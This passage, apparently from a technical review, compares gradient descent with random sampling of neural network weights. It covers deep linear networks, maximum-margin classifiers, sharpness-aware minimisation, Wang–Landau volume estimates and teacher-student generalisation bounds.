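They also compare depths by their evidence, the probability density that the prior assigns to the observed data. With a tight threshold and the same dataset, it is proportional to the acceptance rate of Guess and Check. They find that for wide networks with priors fixed in advance, the evidence is highest at infinite depth. The mixture suggests why depth should grow in proportion to width. Let δ be the logarithm of the ratio between the value of s² that the data suggest and its prior average of 1. For a wide network and many examples,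 the evidence is highest when

(d − 1)/k = √(1 + δ²) − 1.

If the s² inferred from the data is four times the prior average, the evidence is highest with about 71 hidden layers at width 100 and 709 at width 1,000. Fewer layers make the observed scale too unlikely under the prior, while more layers spread the prior over too many other scales and lower the typical s². If the prior already has the right scale, adding hidden layers does not improve the evidence.

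### What finite width changes

At fixed depth, the data have no influence on s² in an infinitely wide network. In 2021, Qianyi Li and Haim Sompolinsky studied the case where the width and the number of examples grow together, with a fixed ratio α = n/k. They integrated over the weights one layer at a time, starting from the output, and found that each integration rescales the similarities between inputs that the remaining layers compute. With one output, the rescaling is a single number per layer. In the notation above, each layer multiplies s² by the number t that solves

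1 − t = α(1 − r t^−(d−1)),

where r is the value of s² suggested by the data. For one hidden layer, α = 1 and r = 4, the solution is t = 2, halfway between 1 and 4 on a logarithmic scale. At α = 0, t = 1 and the data have no effect.

A preference for low rank can only appear with more than one output, because a matrix with a single row has rank at most one. In 2024, Federico Bassetti and co-authors gave an exact formula for the prior with several outputs at finite width, again as a mixture of Gaussians. The random scale becomes a random matrix that also describes how the outputs vary together. For instance, in a two-layer network, given W_2, the columns of W are independent Gaussians with covariance W_2 W_2^T/m′.

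Because of this covariance, the observed entries provide information about the hidden ones. In the matrix of halves, the first column has two equal entries, which is weak evidence that the two outputs tend to rise together, so the posterior average of the hidden entry is positive. For large width k, this average is about 1/(4k), or 0.0025 at width 100, while the correct value is 0.5. As the width grows, W_2 W_2^T approaches the identity, the outputs become independent, and the observed entries no longer provide information about the hidden one. This also explains Alexander and colleagues' theorem that sampling fails in wide networks.

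### Averages and single draws

Many Bayesian results describe predictions averaged over the posterior, but Guess and Check returns a single draw. For squared error, the expected loss of a draw equals the loss of the average plus the variance of the draws. In the matrix of halves with its norm fixed at 1, sampling at depth one gives x = 1/2 or x = −1/2 with equal probability, so the average is x = 0. The average has a loss of 0.25, compared with an expected loss of 0.5 for a single draw. At depth three, averaging lowers the loss from about 0.02 to 0.0004.

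With one output, averaging the predictions of randomly sampled networks removes any effect of depth and width. The part of w that the training data leaves undetermined is as likely to point in one direction as in the opposite one, so the average is always the fit with the smallest norm. Gradient descent on a single weight matrix also reaches this fit when it starts from zero. If the target's coordinates are similar in size in all directions, a single draw from a network with large effective posterior depth has about twice the generalisation loss of the average. Hanin and Zlokapa's optimality result is about choosing the right scale of uncertainty, and does not imply that a single draw generalises well.

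Averaging over posterior draws can also raise the rank. When the data include only the diagonal entries of a 2 by 2 matrix, the sign symmetry of Gaussian weights makes the posterior average of each unobserved entry zero at every depth and width. If both observed entries are 1, the average is the identity matrix, which has rank two, even when nearly every draw is close to rank one.

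## Linear classifiers with one output

When a network has one output, its product matrix is a single row, w, so a bias towards low rank can't explain why one fit generalises better than another. The standard example is classification with two classes. Each training input x_i has a label y_i of 1 or −1, and the network predicts the sign of w·x_i. It classifies example i correctly when w·z_i is positive, where z_i = y_i x_i. The data are linearly separable if some w classifies every example correctly. Only the direction of w affects predictions, and usually many directions separate the data.

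### Why gradient descent maximises the margin

Classifiers are usually trained on the logistic loss, the average of log(1 + e^(−w·z_i)). This loss is positive for every w and approaches zero only as w grows without limit in a separating direction. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, with a single weight matrix, gradient descent converges to the direction with the largest margin, which a support vector machine computes explicitly. The margin of a unit vector u is the smallest of the values u·z_i, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example.

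Once every example is on the correct side of the boundary, example i contributes to the gradient with a weight of about e^(−w·z_i). If w has length 10, an example at distance 1 from the boundary gets about 150 times the weight of one at distance 1.5. As w gets longer, nearly all of the gradient comes from the nearest examples, the support vectors. Each step then adds a positive combination of support vectors to w, and the sum of these steps eventually becomes much larger than the initial w. The limiting direction is therefore a positive combination of the examples nearest to the boundary it defines, which is the optimality condition for the largest margin.

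The theorem holds for every starting point and every small enough fixed step size. For almost all data sets, w after t steps equals ŵ log t plus a bounded remainder, where ŵ is the shortest vector with ŵ·z_i ≥ 1 for every i. The loss falls like 1/t, but the distance to the maximum-margin direction shrinks only like 1/log t. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, the loss falls about a thousandfold while the distance only halves. Soudry and colleagues suggest this slow convergence as a reason further training can help even when the training error is zero.

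Vardi uses the theorem to explain generalisation, because standard bounds guarantee low test error for classifiers with a large margin. He also cites a result by Ohad Shamir showing that training can stop much earlier, since w soon has a sufficient margin on most of the examples.

### Depth leaves the direction unchanged

For a balanced fully connected network of depth d with one output, the end-to-end equation reduces to

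dw/dt = −‖w‖^(2−2/d) (g + (d − 1) g_w),

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to w, and g_w is the part of g along w. The extra term lies along w, so it changes the length of w but not its direction. Only the part of g perpendicular to w can turn it, and the network multiplies that part by the same factor in every perpendicular direction. A direction in which a single layer would stop turning is therefore also one in which a deep network stops turning. Depth does affect the pace. For the same gradient and the same relative growth in length, w turns only 1/d as far.

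*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proved that the limit is the maximum-margin direction at every depth, but assumed that the loss goes to zero and that the weights and gradients converge in direction. *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2018) proved for gradient flow that the loss goes to zero and that the layers align as it does.

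Alignment follows from balancedness. The last layer, W_d, is a single row, so it has rank one. If the layers are balanced, W_{d−1} W_{d−1}^T equals W_d^T W_d, so W_{d−1} also has rank one, and the same argument applies down to the first layer. The output direction of each layer then matches the input direction of the next. From an unbalanced start, the imbalance stays constant while every layer grows without limit, so each layer divided by its norm still approaches a rank-one matrix. The rank-one structure simplifies the weights but doesn't explain the predictions, since w would have rank one even if the layers had full rank.

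The theorem requires training to start at a point that is not stationary and where the loss is no higher than at w = 0. Otherwise training can get stuck at zero, as it did with negative eigenvalues in matrix factorisation. For example, this happens to a two-layer network with one weight per layer if the weights start at 1 and −1 and the only training example is z = 1. For the maximum-margin result, Ji and Telgarsky also assume that the support vectors span the same space as the data.

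### Convolutional layers favour few frequencies

The sum of squared weights lets us compare architectures. Multiplying every layer of a depth-d linear network by a constant c multiplies w by c^d. Vardi describes a general theorem for networks that scale this way, trained by gradient flow on the logistic loss. Once the loss is small enough, the weights converge in direction to a stationary point of the problem of minimising the sum of squared weights subject to w·z_i ≥ 1 for every i.

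In a fully connected network with one output, the only singular value of w is its length, ‖w‖. By the identity used for weight decay, the smallest sum of squared weights that produces w is therefore d‖w‖^(2/d). This increases with ‖w‖ at every depth d, so the shortest w that satisfies the constraints has the smallest sum.

Connecting the layers differently changes the result. In the linear convolutional networks of Gunasekar and colleagues, each hidden layer slides a filter around the input, wrapping at the ends. Such a layer multiplies each frequency of the signal by its own coefficient, so the network is diagonal in the frequency domain. If ŵ_k is the coefficient of w at frequency k, the smallest sum of squares is

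d Σ_k |ŵ_k|^(2/d).

At depth two this penalty is twice the ℓ1 norm of the frequency coefficients, so it favours solutions with few frequencies. At greater depth its exponent falls below 1 and this preference becomes stronger. Diagonal networks also favour sparse solutions, but in the ordinary coordinates.

The single training example z = (1, 2) shows the difference. Its Fourier coefficients at the two frequencies are proportional to 3 and −1.

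| Network | What training minimises | Final direction of w |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, any depth | Length of w | (0.45, 0.89) |
| Diagonal, depth 2 | ℓ1 norm of w | (0, 1) |
| Convolutional, depth 2 | ℓ1 norm of the frequency coefficients | (0.71, 0.71) |

All three networks can express every w and classify the example correctly. From depth three on, the penalty is no longer convex. At those depths, either of the example's two frequencies alone gives a stationary point, so the theorem doesn't determine which one training reaches.

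Gissin and colleagues trained convolutional models, starting from random Gaussian weights, on 200 random Gaussian inputs with 100 dimensions. A vector with only four nonzero frequencies determined the labels. Models of depth one ended near the maximum-margin solution, while deeper models came close to this sparse vector.

The theorem assumes filters as wide as the input. Gunasekar and colleagues note that narrower filters, which are common in practice, can change the bias. The theorem also assumes unlimited training. According to Vardi, if a diagonal network starts from large weights and training stops at a fixed loss such as 10^−10, the network is no longer biased toward sparse solutions, as also happens in regression.

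### An optimiser that behaves differently with depth

*Sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM) is a variant of gradient descent meant to find flat regions of the loss. At each step it moves the weights a distance r in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. Moon, Si and Yun (2026) proved in *Minor First, Major Last* that with a single layer, SAM converges to the same maximum-margin direction as gradient descent. In diagonal networks with two or more layers, SAM can behave very differently from gradient descent, even when the only training example is z = (1, 2).

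One version of SAM measures the distance r separately for each weight. If a two-layer network starts with the same positive weights in both layers, the difference between each weight and r grows exponentially, so a weight that starts above r increases and a weight that starts below r falls to zero. With r = 1 and starting weights of 1.5 and 0.5, the second coefficient falls to zero and w ends in the direction (1, 0). Gradient descent from the same start ends in the direction (0, 1), which is the direction of the larger feature in the example. If both weights start below 1, SAM drives both coefficients to zero.

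A second version measures r as the total distance over all weights. If it reaches zero loss at depth two, it has the same limiting direction as gradient descent, but it takes a different path. In suitable time units, a weight w_j grows at a relative rate of

z_j (1 − r z_j / N), with N = √2 · √(Σ_i z_i² w_i²).

Gradient descent has rates of 1 and 2 for the two features. With r = 1 and all weights at 0.8, SAM has rates of about 0.60 and 0.42, so the smaller feature initially grows faster. As the weights increase, so does N, and the larger feature overtakes the smaller one. If training stops early, the network may rely mainly on the smaller feature, although the limit theorem predicts the larger one.

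### A random separator at every depth

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) studies Guess and Check for classification, where it accepts any network that makes no training errors. For fully connected linear networks with one output and Gaussian weights, we can use symmetry to find which w Guess and Check returns. This is our own derivation, not a theorem from the papers discussed here.

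The vector w equals a W_1, where a is the row vector W_d ⋯ W_2. Rotating the input space does not change the distribution of a Gaussian W_1, and a is independent of W_1, so every direction of w is equally likely, whatever a and the length of w are. Whether w labels the examples correctly depends only on its direction. Guess and Check therefore picks uniformly at random among the directions that separate the examples, at every depth and width. For z = (1, 2), these are the directions within 90 degrees of the maximum-margin direction, and their average angle from it is 45 degrees.

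In matrix sensing, width makes sampling fail and depth can make it succeed. With one output, neither has any effect, so whether the volume hypothesis holds depends only on the data. This result requires only the first layer to be Gaussian, but it depends on Guess and Check testing the labels rather than the logistic loss. If Guess and Check accepted only draws with a small enough logistic loss, draws with long vectors and large margins would be more likely to pass. Depth and width would then affect the result, because they change the distribution of lengths.

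The symmetry also fails for diagonal networks. Each coefficient of w is a product of d independent Gaussian numbers, and the logarithms of the coefficients differ by amounts that grow like √d. In a very deep network, one coefficient is much larger than all the others, so sampling favours sparse solutions too. But in the example, sampling would return a direction near (1, 0) as often as one near (0, 1), whereas gradient descent at depth two always ends at (0, 1).

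### Learning from a linear teacher

Physicists studied random separators long before deep learning, under the name zero-temperature Gibbs learning. In the classical problem, a hidden vector called the teacher labels Gaussian inputs without noise, so the test error of w is its angle to the teacher divided by π. Let α = n/m′ be the number of training examples per input dimension.

Suppose the teacher's direction is uniformly random. Given the data, the teacher is then distributed like a separator drawn by Guess and Check. Let q be the cosine of the angle between two independently drawn separators, which is nearly constant in high dimensions. The cosine between a drawn separator and the teacher is then also q, so the error of Guess and Check is arccos(q)/π.

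Averaging many draws gives a lower error than a single draw. The average has length √q and inner product q with the teacher, so the cosine of the angle between them is √q and the error is arccos(√q)/π. This matches the formula in *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* (2026) for the Bayes-optimal error, the lowest average error any method can achieve. At q = 1/2, the error is 33% for a single draw and 25% for the average.

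Manfred Opper and David Haussler calculated the Bayes-optimal learning curve for noisy labels in 1991, and a 2001 textbook by Engel and Van den Broeck covers the theory. For noiseless labels and large α, *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons* (2020) gives a Bayes-optimal error of about 0.4417/α. Simulations in *Finite size scaling of the bayesian perceptron* confirm the Bayes-optimal curve. As q approaches 1, the ratio of arccos(q) to arccos(√q) approaches √2, so the error of Guess and Check is about 0.62/α. The maximum-margin separator, called the separator of maximum stability in this literature, can't beat the Bayes-optimal error, so with plentiful data gradient descent can reduce the error of a random separator by at most 29%.

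With few examples, the gap is much larger. In high dimensions, a few random examples are nearly perpendicular to one another. A random separator points slightly towards each z_i but is otherwise arbitrary, so its cosine with the teacher is about 2α/π. The maximum-margin separator is close to the sum of the z_i, and its cosine is about √(2α/π). This equals √q for q = 2α/π, so the maximum-margin separator is Bayes-optimal to leading order when α is small. At α = 0.1, the error is about 48% for a random separator and 42% for the maximum-margin separator.

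The first step of gradient descent from w = 0 is also in the direction of the sum of the z_i, because every example contributes equally to the gradient there. Using this sum as the classifier's weights is called the Hebb rule. *Neural Networks*, a review of perceptron learning, gives the rule's error for large α as 1/√(2πα). At α = 100 this is 4.0%, compared with 0.6% for a random separator. A single gradient step is thus better than random sampling when data are scarce but much worse when they are plentiful. Gradient descent then needs its later steps, in which the support vectors dominate the gradient.

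### How good is a typical separator?

In *Good Classifiers are Abundant in the Interpolating Regime*, Theisen, Klusowski and Mahoney (2020) measured the test accuracy of random separators on real images. Guess and Check would have taken far too long, so they used a sampler that moves within the set of separating directions. They drew 10,000 separators for each training set and tested them on 5,000 images of 784 pixels each. With 350 training images of the handwritten digits zero and one, nearly all separators had a test accuracy of at least 95%. On a harder task, distinguishing shirts from trousers, about 60% of separators reached 95% and nearly all reached 92%. By the symmetry argument, a deep linear network with Gaussian weights would give the same results under Guess and Check.

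Theisen and colleagues also found bad separators by adding deliberately mislabelled points to the training set, up to a total of 783, and fitting everything with gradient descent. The resulting classifiers labelled the original training images correctly but got nearly every test image wrong. "Abundant" in the paper's title means that most separators are far better than these worst cases. The experiments do not compare random separators with ordinary gradient descent.

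Chen and El Alaoui (2026), in *How abundant are good interpolators?*, make that comparison on synthetic data and reach a less favourable conclusion. Their data had 3,000 input dimensions and a fixed, moderate signal, and came either from two overlapping Gaussian clusters or from Gaussian inputs with random labels that follow a logistic model. Gradient descent ended closer to the true direction than a typical random separator at every tested value of α, the number of examples per dimension, from 0.01 to 1. They also prove that, for small α, all but an exponentially small fraction of separators have nearly the same test error, so separators as good as the one found by gradient descent are extremely rare. Gradient descent ran for at most 500 steps, so its advantage does not depend on reaching the exact maximum-margin direction.

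Differences in signal strength explain much of the disagreement. Theisen and colleagues assume that all pairs of normalised vectors z_i, including those for test points, have the same positive cosine ρ. For n training examples, the typical error is then (1 − ρ)/(nρ), or 1% for ρ = 1/2 and n = 100. This assumption makes the task easy, because every example points partly in one shared direction. Chen and El Alaoui show that Gaussian clusters satisfy it only if the distance between their centres grows with the dimension. In their own analysis, a typical separator improves with a stronger signal or more examples, and the advantage of gradient descent shrinks as examples are added.

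## Gradient descent and random sampling in nonlinear networks

Practical neural networks apply a nonlinear function, called an activation, between their layers. The most common one is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. With activations, no single product matrix describes the network, so the equations for W no longer apply. Researchers can still compare gradient descent with Guess and Check by running both on the same small task. In most of these comparisons, extra width helps gradient descent more than it helps sampling, as in linear networks. The results conflict on the effect of depth and on whether sampling generalises as well as gradient descent.

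### The case for volume

In 2019, Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis studied which functions a network computes when its weights are random. Some functions are computed by far more weight settings than others. According to Pakman and colleagues, the evidence suggests that a function's probability falls exponentially as its shortest description gets longer. So if the true rule is simple, a random network that fits the data has a good chance of computing something close to it.

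Two years later, Chris Mingard and co-authors argued that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) samples roughly from the posterior, and that most of the preference for good solutions therefore comes from the architecture. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that the approximation behind this argument requires infinite width. In linear networks at the standard starting scale, the two methods agree at infinite width, but only because both fail on the unseen directions.

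In 2023, Ping-yeh Chiang and co-authors ran Guess and Check on small image tasks. They drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, kept the networks that made no training errors, and found that their test accuracy was similar to that of SGD-trained networks with comparable loss. They proposed the volume hypothesis to explain this and treated the implicit bias of SGD as a secondary effect.

### A reply about starting weights and losses

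Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison on tasks with two classes, such as telling apart handwritten digits 0 and 7 (from MNIST) or photographs of birds and ships (from CIFAR10). They used LeNet (a small convolutional network), a fully connected network, and a small ResNet, which has connections that skip layers. The training sets had at most 32 digits or 24 photographs because Guess and Check needs too many draws to fit larger sets. A classifier that labelled images by coin toss would fit 32 of them only once in about four billion draws.

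With 16 training digits, 2,000 networks per method and starting weights between −1 and 1, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy and Guess and Check averaged 82.8%, which agrees with the earlier finding. With smaller starting weights, including Kaiming scaling, the accuracy of SGD rose to 96.3%, while that of Guess and Check hardly changed.

The scale of the weights cannot affect Guess and Check here, because multiplying one layer of a ReLU network without biases by a positive constant multiplies the outputs by the same constant and leaves the predicted class unchanged. The scale does affect SGD. For a layer with 400 inputs, a common form of Kaiming scaling draws weights between about −0.12 and 0.12, so weights drawn between −1 and 1 are eight times larger, and the excess multiplies from layer to layer. The outputs are then so large that the logistic loss is almost zero as soon as the network classifies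 every example correctly. The gradient nearly vanishes, and training stalls while the decision boundary is still close to some of the examples. In linear classifiers, the steps taken after every example is classified correctly maximise the margin.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from Kaiming-scaled networks that Guess and Check had accepted. These networks made no training errors, yet further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case, and the results were similar to those of ordinary SGD. The networks that SGD reaches must therefore occupy only a small share of the volume of networks that fit the training data perfectly, at least with so few examples.

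Their other objection concerns the loss that Chiang and co-authors used to match networks. Scaling up a ReLU network that makes no training errors lowers its logistic loss without changing any prediction, so a fair comparison has to remove the scale first. Chiang and co-authors divided the output by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms. This product can change with width even when the function stays the same. For example, three identity layers leave every vector unchanged at any width, but the product of their Frobenius norms is 125 at width 25 and 1,000 at width 100.

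Peleg and Hein instead divide by the network's greatest sensitivity to a small change in its input, which they measure on the training and test images. Among sampled networks of similar normalised loss, accuracy rises with width under the first normalisation but falls under the second. Peleg and Hein therefore base their main conclusions on average test accuracy, which needs no normalisation.

### Width and depth with a few dozen examples

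To study width, Peleg and Hein used each method to generate 100 networks that fit the training data for each training-set size, and repeated this with four training sets. SGD became more accurate in wider networks of all three architectures. The accuracy of Guess and Check stayed about the same, apart from a slight rise for LeNet on the photographs. The probability that a random draw fits the data also stayed constant. Because widening the networks helped only SGD, they attribute the benefit to SGD's implicit bias. Wider SGD-trained networks also had larger margins.

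Depth had the opposite effect. Extra layers consistently lowered the accuracy of Guess and Check, and either lowered SGD's accuracy or left it unchanged. Peleg and Hein attribute this harm to the architecture, because it appears under both methods. They do not claim that depth hurts in general, since deeper networks do well when data are plentiful.

In deep linear networks, by contrast, extra layers help sampling when the target has rank one, because the product of many random matrices is also nearly rank one (Theorem 2 of Alexander and colleagues). Deep random ReLU networks don't necessarily match pictures of digits in a similar way.

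Deeper networks were also less likely to fit the training data by chance, and Peleg and Hein take this as a sign that deeper networks compute more complex functions. The lower probability alone does not establish this, because random networks can be biased toward giving every input the same label, as the paper notes. Such networks would also rarely fit two classes.

### Estimating volume with a random walk

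Guess and Check cannot handle hundreds of examples or ten classes. Guessing at random among ten labels would fit 30 images with probability 10^−30. The Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists introduced in 2001, estimates the relative volumes of very rare regions without relying on independent random draws to land in them.

The version with binary weights is the easiest to follow. Suppose every weight is 1 or −1, and let g(A, Q) be the number of weight settings that classify A training images and Q test images correctly. A random walk that visited each setting with probability proportional to 1/g would spend equal time at every pair (A, Q), however rare the pair is. Since g is unknown, the algorithm starts from a flat estimate and corrects it during the walk:

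1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and compute the new pair (A′, Q′).
2. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or with certainty if this ratio is above 1.
3. Multiply the estimate of g at the current pair by a factor f above 1, which discourages the walk from returning there.
4. Once the walk has visited all pairs about equally often, replace f with its square root and continue.

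As f approaches 1, the ratios between the estimates stabilize. For settings that classify every training image correctly, g as a function of Q then gives the distribution of test accuracy that Guess and Check would produce. The test images are used only for measurement, since the walk does not select a network for use.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, apply the method to continuous weights. They treat the weights as the positions of atoms and the training loss as potential energy. For larger networks, they move all the weights at once, as in a simulation of molecules. The entropy is the logarithm of the volume of weight settings with a given training loss and test result. They restrict each weight to between −2/√W and 2/√W, where W here is the network's width, because the total volume would otherwise be infinite.

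They compared typical weight settings, which have the highest entropy, with settings that SGD reached at the same training loss:

| Task | Training examples | Trainable parameters | Typical settings compared with SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two spirals, two classes | 40 | 116 in the smallest network | Much higher accuracy |
| House prices | 730 | 6,661 | Lower test loss |
| Handwritten digits | 250 | 362 | Generally higher accuracy |
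| Electronic property of polymers | 449 | 38,501 | Slightly lower or similar test loss |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 2,500 | 43,604 | Higher accuracy |

For the polymer task, Yang and colleagues trained only the final layers of a pretrained language model. As a check on the digits task, they ran an ordinary molecular simulation at low temperature, and its test accuracy slowly rose to the value the random walk had reached.

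Yang and colleagues found that the advantage of typical settings shrank as networks became wider. On a regression task with 250 training points, they tested networks with two hidden layers of width 30, 100, 300 and 1,000. The advantage had disappeared by width 1,000, where the network has over a million parameters. They found the same trend on the house, digit and polymer tasks. The linear results also suggest that width reduces the advantage, although here sampling only loses its advantage and does not fall to chance.

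The choice of optimiser also affects the comparison. Yang and colleagues used plain SGD for the five tasks in the table because other researchers had found that it usually generalises better than Adam. For the width experiment they switched to Adam because SGD performed much worse. A lead over SGD may therefore be partly due to a poor optimiser.

### The effect of more training images

Pakman and colleagues suggest that dataset size explains the conflict, since Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples and most of the datasets in the entropy study were much larger. To test this, they applied the Wang–Landau method to networks with binary weights, trained on 30, 300 or 600 images. The images came from the ten classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. The base network has one convolutional layer, a hidden layer of 64 neurons and about 76,000 weights. A deeper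 version adds a second convolutional layer, and a wider one doubles the hidden layer to 128 neurons.

Several walks ran in parallel on overlapping ranges of test accuracy and exchanged weight settings. The slowest estimate still took 645 hours. Gradient training used Adam together with BinaryConnect, which updates real-valued weights but runs the network with their signs. The table gives the most probable test accuracy of a random perfect fit and how many percentage points higher gradient training scored. GD uses all training images at every step, and SGD uses a small batch. Each cell lists the values for 30, 300 and 600 training images.

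| Data and network | Random sampling (%) | Lead of GD | Lead of SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5, 66.6, 75.0 | 30.2, 16.6, 13.5 | 27.4, 11.7, 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5, 70.5, 72.9 | 25.7, 8.3, 12.6 | 16.7, 6.5, 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9, 68.7, 77.1 | 28.6, 15.4, 11.9 | 27.1, 14.9, 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7, 62.1, 67.3 | 27.1, 14.4, 9.1 | 24.6, 7.3, 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4, 61.5, 65.6 | 21.2, 11.3, 5.4 | 17.5, 6.1, 6.8 |
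| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4, 62.0, 68.1 | 27.8, 15.5, 11.5 | 25.6, 14.9, 11.7 |

Gradient training's lead shrinks sharply between 30 and 300 images in every row. The trend is weaker between 300 and 600 images, where GD's lead shrinks in five of the six rows but SGD's shrinks in only three. In the other three rows, SGD's lead changes by about one point or less, well within the spread that Pakman and colleagues report for SGD.

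All accuracies approach 100% as data are added, so GD's lead in percentage points can shrink without the methods becoming equivalent. As with random linear separators, the difference between the errors can vanish without their ratio approaching 1. On MNIST, a sampled base network makes 1.7 times as many test errors as one trained by GD with 30 images (71.5% compared with 41.3%), and 2.2 times as many with 600 images (25.0% compared with 11.5%). This ratio rises for all three networks on MNIST and falls for all three on Fashion-MNIST.

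The advantage of gradient descent is still large when measured in training data. In every row, sampling with 600 images is less accurate than GD with 300. The experiments stop there, so they do not show whether the gap eventually closes. Pakman and colleagues also find that test accuracy varies less among perfect fits as the training set grows, but it concentrates around a value still below GD's accuracy. They caution that binary weights and moderate network sizes differ from normal practice.

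Dataset size alone also doesn't explain why the earlier studies disagree. Yang and colleagues found that typical settings beat SGD with 40 spiral points and with 250 digits, whereas Pakman and colleagues found sampling 6.5 to 14.9 points behind SGD with 300 digits. Yang's digit network had 362 continuous parameters and Pakman's networks had at least 76,000 binary ones, so network size or weight type may explain the difference. The result plausibly depends on the number of examples relative to width, but neither group varied both over a wide range.

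Doubling the hidden layer raised the accuracy of sampling by one to two and a half points in five of six cases, unlike in Peleg and Hein's experiments. The extra convolutional layer raised it in three cases and lowered it in three.

### Many copies of a small network

Several theorems guarantee that sampling generalises if a small network, called the teacher, could have produced the labels. The large network that Guess and Check samples is called the student. Buzaglo and colleagues prove such a result for binary classification when each weight is equally likely to take any of Q values, including zero.

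Let p be the probability that a random student computes exactly the same function as the teacher. Such a student makes no training errors, so Guess and Check needs at most about 1/p draws before it stops. In effect, it chooses from a list of 1/p candidates, which it could have drawn before seeing the data. A candidate with a test error of at least ε fits n independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is below e^(−εn). The expected number of bad candidates that pass is then at most about e^(−εn)/p, which is small once n is well above log(1/p)/ε. Their exact condition for a test error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, is

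n > (log(1/p) + 3 log(2/δ)) / ε.

The remaining step is to show that p is not too small. Suppose the teacher and student both have d_0 inputs, one hidden layer and no biases, and that the teacher has h* hidden neurons and the student has h. The student computes the same function as the teacher if h* of its neurons have the teacher's incoming and outgoing weights and the rest have outgoing weights of zero. The incoming weights of the rest can take any values because they don't affect the output. This fixes d_0 h* + h weights, so p is at least Q^−(d_0 h* + h).

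Suppose there are ten inputs, two teacher neurons and 100 student neurons, and each weight is −1, 0 or 1. The copy fixes 120 of the student's 1,100 weights. For a test error below 10% with 95% probability, the condition requires about 1,430 examples, compared with about 12,000 for the standard bound, which counts all possible students.

The argument extends to any depth and to any activation that maps zero to zero. The identity does, so the theorem covers deep linear classifiers with weights of this kind. Buzaglo and colleagues also consider networks in which each neuron has an extra scaling weight. A single zero scaling weight then switches off a neuron, so copies are more common and fewer examples are enough.

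They also apply the bound to ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, to find how small a teacher must be for the bound to match the test errors of real networks. For a test error of 25%, the teacher could have only about 5% as many channels per layer as ResNet50, and about 159,000 parameters. Nobody knows whether such a network exists, since no known network classifies ImageNet perfectly.

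The theorem does not apply to the experiments of Pakman and colleagues, because the weights in their networks are 1 or −1 and cannot be zero. A similar count would give no guarantee for these experiments either, because copying even one hidden neuron fixes 1,176 incoming binary weights, which contribute about 815 to log(1/p), more than the 600 images available.

### Continuous weights and wrong labels

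With continuous weights, an exact copy of this kind has probability zero, because some weights must take particular values. Buzaglo and colleagues extend their result to continuous weights for networks with one hidden layer, assuming that the examples stay a certain distance from the boundaries where the teacher's neurons change sign. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves a version for ReLU networks of any depth. The student has width W and depth D, and its weights and biases are drawn uniformly between −M and M. The paper assumes that some network of width w and depth d, no larger than the student, matches the target to within τ/2 on every input. The error is the probability that the student's output on a new input differs from the target by more than τ.

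The proof constructs a set of near-copies of the small network with positive volume. It extends the small network to depth D and then places it in the first w neurons of each layer of the student. Weights between these neurons may vary within short intervals around the small network's values. The remaining neurons receive only small weights from the first w and have biases close to −M, so their inputs are negative and ReLU sets their outputs to zero. The weights leaving these remaining neurons can then take any value, because they multiply zero.

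Out of roughly W²D weights, this construction restricts only about wWD. The intervals have to be shorter for a deeper small network, because small changes can grow exponentially from layer to layer, and this contributes a factor of d. The resulting error is at most of order

wdWD/n,

up to logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the numbers of inputs and outputs. For example, if w = d = 2, W = 1,000 and D = 10, then wdWD is 40,000, whereas the student has about ten million weights.

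A small network only needs to approximate the target. For smooth functions, the error tolerance τ can shrink as the number of examples n grows, and Madhow and Wang obtain an average error that falls as a power of n. With two inputs and bounded second derivatives, this average error falls roughly as n^(−1/3) for a sufficiently large student.

The second main theorem allows an adversary to change m of the labels by bounded amounts. The sampled network must fit these wrong labels, so it cannot equal the target, but its error on new inputs is at most of order W(wD + m)d/n. To show that enough volume exists, the proof adds small components to the network that produce narrow spikes at the altered examples. This requires extra width of about m/D and a large enough M. A sampled network need not contain these components.

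If a fixed fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the bound is roughly W times ε, up to further factors. At width 100, it therefore guarantees nothing unless far fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong. Madhow and Wang also note that this result holds only at a particular number of examples, with depth growing in proportion to that number, and that the guarantee eventually gets worse as n increases.

### When a random fit is exact

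In *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025) ask when a randomly chosen network that fits the training data perfectly has a test error of exactly zero. They consider regression without noise and assume that the student can reproduce the teacher exactly. The activation must have a convergent power series, as the identity, sigmoid and hyperbolic tangent do, which excludes ReLU.

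The argument is a dimension count. Let P be the number of student parameters, and let T be the dimension of the set of parameter settings that compute the teacher's function. These settings fit every example, so their dimension stays at T as examples are added. Each example imposes an equation that removes at least one dimension from the set of other settings that fit the data, so after n examples that set has dimension at most P − n. Once n is at least P − T + 1, the wrong fits have a lower dimension than the correct ones and therefore zero volume among all fits, so a random perfect fit is correct with probability one.

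For deep linear networks, Yoshida and colleagues give a threshold of one more example than the teacher has parameters, whatever the size of the student. Each of their examples includes the complete output vector, so m′ + 1 generic examples determine a linear map with biases and m′ inputs. The teacher has at least m′ + 1 parameters, so at their threshold every perfect fit is correct, and gradient descent and sampling must agree. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the failure of sampling in wide linear networks.

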